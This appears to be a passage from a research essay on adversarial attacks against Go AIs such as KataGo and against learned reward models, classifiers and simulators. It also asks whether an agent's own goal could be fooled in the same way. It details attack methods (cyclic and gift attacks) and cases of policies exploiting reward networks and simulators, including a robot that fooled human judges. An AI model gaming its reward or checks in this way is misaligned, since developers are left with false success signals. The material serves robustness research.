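- From about 270 million steps, it mostly used rings.
- Towards 500 million steps, it learned to set its traps further ahead and began to beat KataGo with search.

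The adversary thus reached harder errors by first finding easier ones. An error with no easier ones along the way would probably have been much harder to find.

Errors are also harder to reach when the victim looks ahead, because the adversary needs deeper traps. The pass attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. For the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. In games that the adversary won, the average was 6.4 moves with 1,600 visits and 8.4 with 10 million. Two more moves were apparently enough to defeat a search about 6,000 times as large in those games. When the researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five decisive positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

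### What ordinary play misses

The cyclic weakness persisted through more than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play. KataGo had probably encountered some large rings during training. Wu estimates that they arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, which could still mean tens of thousands of them in 56.6 million games. But the error probably led to few losses in those games, because KataGo's opponent had the same weakness.

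An error can evidently survive a very long period of ordinary practice and still be easy for a directed search to find. The pass attack took very little effort to find, even though Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found most of the easily discovered weaknesses. A good record in ordinary use therefore shows that the agent rarely meets errors there, but not that a deliberate search would have trouble finding them.

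Strange play alone rarely beat the runner, the sumo wrestlers or the patched KataGo, but it sometimes beat KataGo without the patch. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search or the patch, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. The final network lost up to 45% of its games to an opponent that played random moves near the edge of the board. Just 4 visits of search kept these simple strategies from working well against either version.

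A directed search works less well against networks other than its target. As the pass adversary specialised in beating the final KataGo network, its win rate against the version from a quarter of the way through training fell to about 22%. A very early version also resisted attacks tuned to its successors. The Go expert suggested that this was because it often played unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. It did not seem to recognise the trap, since it still lost some games. It had also quickly lost to an earlier attack trained against it, so resisting the later attacks did not mean it was hard to exploit.

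The pass attack also suggests that KataGo's error came from a lack of relevant training rather than a limit on what such networks can learn. The pass adversary won 247 of 250 games (98.8%) against KataGo, yet in every game KataGo's value head estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. The adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on such games, estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6% on average, close to its actual win rate.

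## Whether training can remove the reachable errors

If a network has only a few reachable errors, its developers could eventually find and train on all of them. Retraining did not make the robot runner hard to beat, but Gleave and colleagues tried only one round. KataGo is a better test because it is far stronger and its developers have trained it on cyclic positions for years. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this training and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

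The researchers chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and nobody can exploit a perfect player, so in principle a program can become harder to fool without losing ordinary skill. Novices can also learn from a short explanation to stop the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

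### KataGo's own patch

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play training games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players then found other kinds of ring, which the developers added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The original adversary eventually stopped winning, but this took several hundred million training steps. But an adversary can also keep learning. Wang and colleagues trained theirs further against a patched version from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later versions. In the table, "extra training" means the training each attacker received after starting from an earlier adversary.

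| KataGo version | Attack | Extra training (GPU-days) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | about 1,700 | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 293 | – | 75% | 56% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks that beat it. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won most of its games by luring KataGo into building a larger, more oblong ring.

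The patch may still have removed many errors. The ring-building attacker that beat the December 2023 version made almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary varied the shape more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attacker had to be more precise because KataGo had fewer weaknesses left.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the original attack, also found this one harder. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. He succeeded by making his last threat against the ring look like an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere. With the larger ring, however, he beat the same version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

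### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on two rules of Go and involves no ring. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, can never be captured. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

The adversary first sets up a group with only one secure eye, which KataGo should eventually capture. The attack then runs as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to this group and adds a second stone beside it, for no good reason.
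2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return. This would restore exactly the position before its gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next move to secure a second eye, and the whole group survives.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. Its later offers at moves 344 and 366 each revived a group that should have died, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

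The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives the moves they forbid as input. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. One plausible explanation is that superko so rarely affects the value of a position that training provides little signal for learning when it does.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the error was probably not a side effect of the patch. It had survived years of self-play, and attacks on KataGo revealed it only after Tseng and colleagues started a new search from an early, non-cyclic version of the adversary.

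Extra search helps much more against this attack than against rings, because the damage comes only a few moves after the gift, whereas a ring attacker can set its trap further ahead. The attacker's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. With more search, the attack works only if KataGo rates the area highly enough to play there but doesn't search it closely enough to find what happens next.

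### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers spent only a tiny part of its training on rings. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence, starting from the unpatched 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest attacker, then froze it and trained the attacker to beat it.

During the defence phases, the program played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so games against the attacker supplied about a tenth of the new training data. The coverage bound helps explain why this worked against a fixed attacker. With that share of the data, no state can be more than about ten times as common in games against the attacker as in the data overall, so the ratio C is at most about ten. If the program's own play doesn't change much, a low error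 rate in training then guarantees a fairly low error rate against that attacker. There is no such limit on C for a new attacker.

The results fit this pattern. Given 256 visits, each new version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, and it kept its defences against earlier attackers. The last attacker, which the final program had never faced in training, did much better. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against the final program without using any of the intermediate ones. The last column shows each attacker's total training compute as a share of the final program's.

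| Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh attacker, from an early version of the original adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Fresh attacker, from the final version of the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

All three used cyclic attacks, which differed in details such as the size of the inner group and how its stones connected. A human who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop the others, but the program apparently learned about a series of particular rings rather than the general idea that a ring can be captured.

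The attackers did not need to search more than the program to win, although they used 600 visits per move against its 512. With 64 visits, the fresh attackers and the gift attacker won between 55% and 91% of their games against their respective targets. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

The ninth-round attacker also won 66% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had not trained against that version. The two programs had learned about rings in different ways and from different examples, but they still shared some errors.

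In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains why there are so many errors. Whether a ring survives depends on how many liberties and eyes each group has, whether groups share liberties, and how three or four groups interact. These details can combine in an enormous number of ways. A network can learn to judge most combinations correctly and still fail on a few, and an attacker needs only one of these failures that it can bring about reliably.

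### What the defences cost the attacker

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on how far the program searches.

The nine rounds helped a great deal at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days of training, the original adversary had won 94% of its games against the 2022 KataGo, which had no special training on rings. The first fresh attacker was winning only 4% against the final program after 1,401 GPU-days, and its progress had stalled. But at 256 visits, the same attacker was winning more than 60% after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program.

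The ninth-round attacker overcame the defence even at high search, but its training took 7,337 GPU-days in total, more than three times as much as the original adversary's. Someone who already had the eighth-round attacker would have needed only the last 1,005 of those. The extra training needed to beat KataGo's own patch fell from about 1,100 GPU-days for the December 2023 version to 293 for the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues attribute the slower progress against the older version to a longer curriculum and an unlucky choice of ring, and don't think that version was harder to beat.

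Training the program to beat fixed attackers took much less compute than training the attackers. Over the nine rounds, the program took 282 GPU-days to train and its attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the second and third rounds, the program needed only 16 and 10 GPU-days. These figures somewhat understate the compute needed for defence, because the defender must also train attackers to practise against. They still suggest that fixing known errors is easy and that finding them takes most of the compute.

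The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final program was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of games between them. The final program was still far stronger than any human.

A developer who measures progress by attacking the program may also be misled. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly once their targets used at least 16 visits, which might have looked like success for the defence. But the ninth-round attacker beat all of those targets, even at 4,096 visits. The weaker attackers had probably settled on poor tactics and kept refining them. The same could be true of the two fresh attackers that failed against the final program at 4,096 visits.

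Training clearly made errors harder to find in some cases, particularly errors that survive a long search. It did not make the remaining errors unreachable, and attackers that found them could often exploit them in most of their games. A defence that makes attacks harder to find may be enough against an opponent with limited resources, but it gives less protection against one that can keep searching or start from someone else's finished attack.

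### Replacing the convolutional network

Training on more rings might have worked poorly because of KataGo's network architecture. Wu theorized that the liberty counts a convolutional network passes from stone to stone can go round a ring more than once. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* discusses a variant of this theory, in which the network counts the same eye repeatedly. That could produce an even more confident error, because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training data, whatever surrounds them.

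A vision transformer, another type of network for images, handles distance differently. Tseng and colleagues' version divides the board into patches of two points by two, and in each layer every patch can draw on information from all the others. The team hoped this would help it handle large rings better, according to *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work.

According to Go Magic, Wu had long ago added a mechanism to KataGo's network that pools information from the whole board within a single layer. This should have helped if rings fooled the network only because it could not combine distant information, so there was already some reason to doubt that explanation. A network with access to the whole board may still learn to count locally, since local counting works for almost every group it encounters.

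Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but they estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and better than them with 65,536. *Vision transformer* describes three games against professionals. The transformer won two and lost the other after mishandling the "flying dagger" opening.

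The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This extra training was about 73% of the transformer's own, a far larger share than for the attacks on KataGo, mainly because the transformer had trained for so little time. The adversary's total training was 467% of the transformer's, but most of that had gone into learning to beat KataGo. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits.

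A hand-made position on an 11×11 board shows the error clearly. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The ring therefore appears to cause the error, which is another false activation of an estimated chance of winning. With 2,048 visits on the original position, the transformer mostly corrected the error and gave White 6.5%.

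These results show that the error does not require a convolutional network. Wu may still be right about how convolutional networks count, because transformers might learn a similar shortcut. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might do better. But the failure on small boards is evidence against the idea that 16 layers were simply too few to follow a large ring.

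Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by alternating convolutional and transformer blocks. They built one ten-block network with only convolutional blocks and another with three transformer blocks. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

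The choice of architecture therefore seems to matter somewhat. But the adversary had not trained against either network, and the result resembles the early success of KataGo's patch, which stopped the original adversary but not its successors. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go, which may explain some of the difference.

### The remaining suspicion of self-play

Convolution has been ruled out as a necessary cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, a program's opponent is a copy that shares its weaknesses and so rarely exploits them. The two copies can come to judge groups in a way that works well when they play each other but fails badly against anyone else.

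Consistent with this, the transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger. A small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison followed the same pattern.

Self-play is probably not necessary for the error, according to results from Ju and colleagues, who did not set out to test this. They trained both of their networks for 19×19 Go on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The convolutional network still badly misjudged which player would end up owning the stones in a ring. A simpler explanation is that large, vulnerable rings are rare in both human and self-play games, so networks learn little about them from either. If so, self-play contributes to the error mainly because it keeps failing to produce the missing examples, however long it runs.

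### Proposed routes to robustness

Because blocking known attacks takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of them might eventually protect a Go program fully. They propose that researchers either develop methods that find attacks with less compute or make programs learn more from each attack. The second approach would address the main failure of the nine rounds, in which what the program learned about one ring carried over poorly to the next.

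Latent adversarial training alters a network's intermediate values directly instead of searching for inputs that produce them, so it might take less compute than playing thousands of games to set up each error. But some of the altered values may correspond to no position that legal moves can reach, so some of the training might go toward preventing errors that the environment already rules out.

They also suggest training methods that do not rely on a single opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a pool of strategies and trains new ones against mixtures of the old. DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, aims to approach a Nash equilibrium. Agents trained this way might discover the cyclic attack on their own and learn to resist it. In simpler contests, most of the two-player methods tested made policies harder to exploit, but none made them safe.

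Another option is to let the victim keep learning while attackers probe it, so that it could respond before they perfect an attack. This would remove the fixed target that every attack on KataGo has relied on, but developers could no longer be sure that the program in use is the one they tested.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to add cyclic positions to its training. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. The interview appeared no later than March 2026, but it may have taken place well before it was published, since the interviewer describes the research on cyclic attacks as a year or two old.

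The networks have also changed since Tseng and colleagues attacked them. The KataGo project's training site lists a larger and stronger convolutional network from April 2026, and the project introduced transformer-based networks in the summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted the new networks, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Greater strength did not protect the earlier networks, and a transformer trained by self-play was also vulnerable. But the new networks are much stronger than that transformer, and KataGo deliberately trains on rings, so the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a poor guide to how the new networks would do against a newly trained attacker.

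## Agents without an opponent

An agent can fool a learned network even when it has no opponent. Robot developers often train a network to score a robot's behaviour from camera images, then train the robot's policy to raise that score. Some also train a network to simulate the environment, so the policy can practise without a real robot. Either way, training rewards the policy for reaching states where the network errs in the policy's favour. An opponent might block the way to such a state, but the network cannot, because it never takes a turn.

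### Mistakes by programmers, judges and networks

Sometimes a policy earns reward without doing its task because a programmer wrote a poor reward by hand, not because the policy fooled a network. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaner robot rewarded for picking up dirt could keep dumping it and picking it up again.

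Human judges also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The post presents this as a trick on the human evaluators, whose judgements trained the reward network. The network may have predicted their approval correctly. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by helping the evaluators judge depth.

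To show that an activation is false, one needs an independent measure of success and some reason to think that whoever supplied the training labels would have rejected the behaviour.

### Early experiments, 2017–2018

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward networks on comparisons. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. The network gives each clip a total score, and the model assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

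e^(score of clip 1) / (e^(score of clip 1) + e^(score of clip 2)).

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, while the policy learns to raise the score. The comparisons normally continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The true game score, which the policy never received, revealed the failure. A program generated these comparisons from the true score, so human error did not cause the failure. But this is a weak example of a false activation, because the network may have correctly rated returning the ball as good and never learned what wins points.

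Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) provide a clearer case in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games using comparisons collected throughout training, then froze the reward network from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those games, their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed. The labels again appear to have come from a program that knew the true score, which would make the network the source of the error.

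These frozen networks had guided their first agents to good scores, so they were apparently reliable on the states those agents visited. But the new agents reached other states using only ordinary game controls.

Fu and colleagues studied success classifiers, which estimate the probability that a state counts as success. They compared a fixed classifier, trained to distinguish examples of success from states visited by a random policy, with one that they kept retraining, using states from the current policy as examples of failure. The table shows the agents' final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, when they earned reward at every step.

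| Task | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal 3 metres away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot made almost no progress. Fu and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit such a classifier, but final distances do not measure how often the classifier accepted a wrong state. A policy may also fail because the classifier's output does not guide it toward the goal. The retrained classifier outperformed the true success signal on two tasks because the true signal gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. Some of the retrained classifier's advantage over the fixed one therefore came from better guidance, and perhaps not much from fewer false activations.

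### Exploiting a learned simulator

*World Models* (2018) describes an agent that learned to play a game inside a neural-network simulator. In the game, monsters shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The simulator learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the agent dies. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement can do in the real game.

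The researchers noticed the problem from the agent's behaviour inside the simulator. The simulator's temperature sets how much randomness it adds to its predictions. They later trained agents at different temperatures and tested them in the real game, where a random policy scores 210.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
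| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never shoot whatever the agent does, so the result in the first row comes from a broken simulator, not from the agent's steering. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the simulator's errors less controllable and harder to exploit, because a move that stops a fireball only some of the time is a less reliable way to survive. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.

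A learned simulator removes much of the protection that environment dynamics might offer. A fallible network determines which states can follow which, so an agent can reach states in the simulator that no sequence of actions would produce in the real game. The agent in *World Models* also had an unusual advantage because its policy received the simulator's internal state, which the paper compares to access to a game engine's memory.

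### Robots and vision-language rewards

Many developers now score robots with vision-language models, which take images and text and so can judge many different tasks from written instructions. These models make some obvious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

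In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on such scores, using a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated arm had completed an assembly task with a nut. The predicted reward climbed during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to collect this reward.

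Some networks trained specifically to score robots have a subtler weakness. *Robometer* (2026) reports that the RoboReward network often gave top marks to a real robot for picking up the wrong object. Training with RoboReward raised the robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 55%, while training with a new network, also called Robometer, raised it to 85%. On a two-stage task, RoboReward left the success rate at 20% and Robometer raised it to 70%.

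But Robometer can make the same mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen copy of Robometer as the reward. They used the drawers' positions in the simulator, which Robometer does not receive, to count how often the arm opened the upper drawer instead. They also tested some of the policies on a real arm.

| Reward in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
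|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate, so a developer watching only that number would see nothing wrong. But the simulated arm opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one, and the real arm did so more often. With 120 real-arm trials per reward, the gap of 14 percentage points between the two rewards could reasonably be anywhere from 4 to 25. In simulation, training on RoboReward raised the wrong-drawer rate by about as much as training on Robometer did.

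Luo and colleagues explain this with the formula given earlier for training on a flawed judge, in which training multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(β × score). When β is small, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, any outcome can replace any other, so the relevant comparison is with the average over all attempts. Under the starting policy, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little, must have averaged about 0.18. Training turned many of these failures into successes and many others into wrong-drawer failures.

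Those low-scoring failures also made Robometer look accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

In a second task, whether the same flaw did harm depended on the environment. The arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy of nearly the same colour. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and reduced it from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped. Luo and colleagues predicted both results before training.

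The rings in Go almost never occur in ordinary play, but here the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, and training only made the error more common. It still seems fair to call the error a false activation. *Robometer* describes training examples that pair a video with the instruction for a different task and assign it zero progress, so the network's score should depend on the instruction. But when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Perhaps few of its training pairs differed only in which of several similar objects the robot should move. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such pairs.

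### Why updating the network helps

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, report that a fixed classifier fails because the policy, as it learns, reaches states unlike those the classifier was trained on, and some of them fool the classifier. Updating the classifier adds labels for the states the policy now visits, which keeps the ratio C in the coverage bound low for the current policy.

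Singh and colleagues get these labels by having the robot regularly show its user the unlabelled state with the highest estimated chance of success and ask whether it is a success. Only states with high scores can be false activations, and the policy is heading for those states. In experiments with a real robot, which included placing books on a shelf and draping cloth, 25 to 75 such questions per run were enough. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well.

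Fu and colleagues' method needs no further human labels because it counts every state the policy visits as a failure. This mislabels some real successes once the policy improves. But the user's original examples still count as successes, so a state equally common among those examples and the policy's visits should score about one half. A state that only the policy visits scores much lower, which removes the incentive to go there.

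Ibarz and colleagues found that agents in Atari games persistently exploited the reward network only when it was frozen. If comparisons continue during training, a judge can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. Even then, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

Simulators can benefit in the same way. *World Models* proposes that developers repeatedly run the improved agent in the real environment and retrain the simulator on what happens. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) applies a similar cycle to robot policies that follow written instructions. As a policy improves, it makes different mistakes, which the simulator's original training data may not cover, so the method adds recordings of the updated policy to that data.

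Another remedy is to keep simulated episodes short. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a simulator's prediction errors accumulate and that a policy can exploit them. If each simulated step had a 1% chance of a serious error, 63% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one, compared with 10% of ten-step episodes. A policy that had learned to cause errors would encounter them more often. According to *HaWMPO* (2026), WoVR starts simulated episodes from selected key frames and updates the policy and the simulator together. However, *WoVR+* (2026) says that researchers have not done enough work on combining a reliable simulator with effective exploration.

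### When updating fails

Updating with more labels cannot correct an error that the judge shares. If OpenAI's evaluators had kept labelling the false grasp from the same camera angle, they would only have reinforced the error, so they needed a better view. Ibarz and colleagues found a related problem in some Atari games. Human judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

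Updates also come late, since the policy has to visit a bad state before anyone can label it. The delay hardly matters in a video game, which can be restarted, but it is serious if a single visit does lasting damage.

A long history of updates also doesn't make a network safe to freeze. The Atari reward networks had learned from as many as 6,800 comparisons, spread over a full training run, and new agents still exploited them in three of the nine games. Singh and colleagues write that ruling out exploitation completely would require examples of failure from the entire state space. Similarly, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against and then lost to new ones.

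Labeling also takes a lot of work. One training run in the drawer task produces 5,040 attempts, and a learned reward is useful largely because nobody has to label them all.

### Making a fixed network harder to exploit

Luo and colleagues propose a check that takes less work and can be done before training. A developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the results, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the outcomes those failures could replace. The check correctly predicted whether training would make these failures more common in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. But it can test only the kinds of failure that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss an error like KataGo's rings if the starting policy never reached one.

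Gumbsch and colleagues use a few demonstrations to improve the vision-language model's instructions before training, and leave the model itself unchanged. On clips from a task in which the robot moves a can, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished attempts with the original instructions and none with the improved ones, but the share of real successes it recognised also fell from 100% to 68.8%. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the improved instructions raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points and matched training on the true reward. However, the unfinished attempts were the early parts of successful demonstrations, so rejecting all of them is only weak evidence of how the model would judge the new kinds of failure that a policy might produce.

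*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores changes instead of states. Its network uses the images so far to predict the change that a successful attempt would produce next, then compares the actual change with that prediction in direction and size. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward, even though the network stays frozen. A policy can't get a high score just by reaching a state that looks good, because its movements along the way must also resemble progress.

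For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues removed the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again, and gave the new images to Robometer. An arm that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have opened nothing. Wrong-drawer failures ended at about 16% in simulation, the same as with the true reward, and at 10.8% on the real arm, and success rates did not fall. The method needs no labels and no change to Robometer, but it works only where developers can reset objects after an attempt, which in practice means training in a simulator.

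## Whether the game results carry over to an agent's own goal

Robometer is a separate network from the policy it scores, so developers can check, correct or replace it. A goal feature is part of the agent's own network and keeps influencing its choices after training ends. If the feature responds strongly to the wrong states, the agent may work towards those states with nobody checking the results. The game experiments seem to support this worry, but applying them to an agent's own goal requires several premises, some much better supported than others.

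### The argument premise by premise

Take again the mouse that can push blocks and whose goal feature tracks cheese. The argument that it will end up building block arrangements instead of looking for cheese has five premises:

1. Some block arrangements cause false activations of the feature.
2. At least one of these arrangements is reachable through the mouse's actions.
3. It is controllable, so some policy produces it reliably.
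4. It is findable through training or planning.
5. Something pushes the mouse towards a high value of the feature, and not towards cheese.

Go provides very good evidence that false activations can survive in a highly capable network, since KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until just before it loses. Other networks probably have them too. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues wrote that they knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They used "solve" to mean only that attackers could not in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

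Networks that learned to tell two spheres apart had errors even though that task is very simple. A feature that tracks something simpler than a large ring may still have fewer errors, since judging a large ring may take exact counting.

KataGo's games also show that legal moves can produce false activations, but both players contributed. KataGo built the ring only after the adversary had placed a small group for it to surround, whereas the mouse would have to produce a false activation entirely through its own actions.

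The evidence about steering and searching concerns the adversary, which learned to bring about states that fool KataGo in most of its games. This is weak evidence about how well KataGo could steer itself into a false activation. Agents trained on learned rewards are closer to the mouse's situation, because no opponent helped them reach the states that fooled the reward network.

The game results give the least support to the remaining premise, that something pushes the agent towards the feature rather than the property. Both players in the Go experiments trained on real wins and losses, so neither was rewarded for raising a feature that no longer correlated with winning.

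### KataGo's value head as a goal-like feature

KataGo's value head is the closest thing in the games to a goal feature, because KataGo tends to choose moves that raise the head's output. On this view, when KataGo builds a ring and leaves it undefended, a goal-like feature leads it to states that the feature wrongly rates as winning. This is an interpretation; Wang and colleagues describe the value head as an estimate of the win rate and do not discuss whether KataGo has goals.

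The interpretation fits the facts, but the error may not have attracted KataGo to the ring. While its estimate is so high, many of its other moves probably lead to positions with similar estimates. If so, the value head rates the ring about the same as a safe move. The error then keeps KataGo from avoiding the ring, and the adversary steers the game into it.

A false activation can lead a program to choose a position when the correctly valued alternatives score lower. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position with a ring, although Black was winning. Suppose a program playing White with that value head could move either into this position or into one where it correctly estimated a 50% chance of winning. Without further search, it would choose the ring and give up an even chance of winning for a much smaller one. To test this directly,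 researchers could give a program many such choices and count how often it completed the ring when a better move was available.

The value head already outputs close to its maximum of 1 for real wins, so a false win can score as high as a real one but barely higher. A feature like the mouse's may have no such limit. The agent's attraction to a state that falsely activates the feature would then depend on how inflated the activation is and how long the state takes to reach.

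Suppose real cheese gives the feature a value of 10 and is five steps away, while a block arrangement gives it a value of 30 but takes 50 steps to build. If each step of delay reduces a result's worth by 1%, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5, and the arrangement is worth 30 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 18. A mouse that maximised the feature would start building. If each step reduces it by 5% instead, the cheese is worth about 7.7 and the arrangement about 2.3, so the mouse would go to the cheese. The more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the more it can gain from errors that take a long time to set up.

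### How the games differ from an agent with a flawed goal

In Go, the opponent was mostly responsible for finding and setting up the error. KataGo repeatedly met large vulnerable rings only because someone had trained a program to produce them. A lone agent usually has no such opponent, so anything that pushes it towards its errors has to come from its own training or planning.

The adversary also gained only from states in which KataGo was wrong. An agent that raises its own goal feature gains equally from true and false activations, and it will often find the true ones easier to reach because it practised on those. A high success rate for adversaries therefore does not imply that an agent pursuing its own feature would reach false activations nearly as often.

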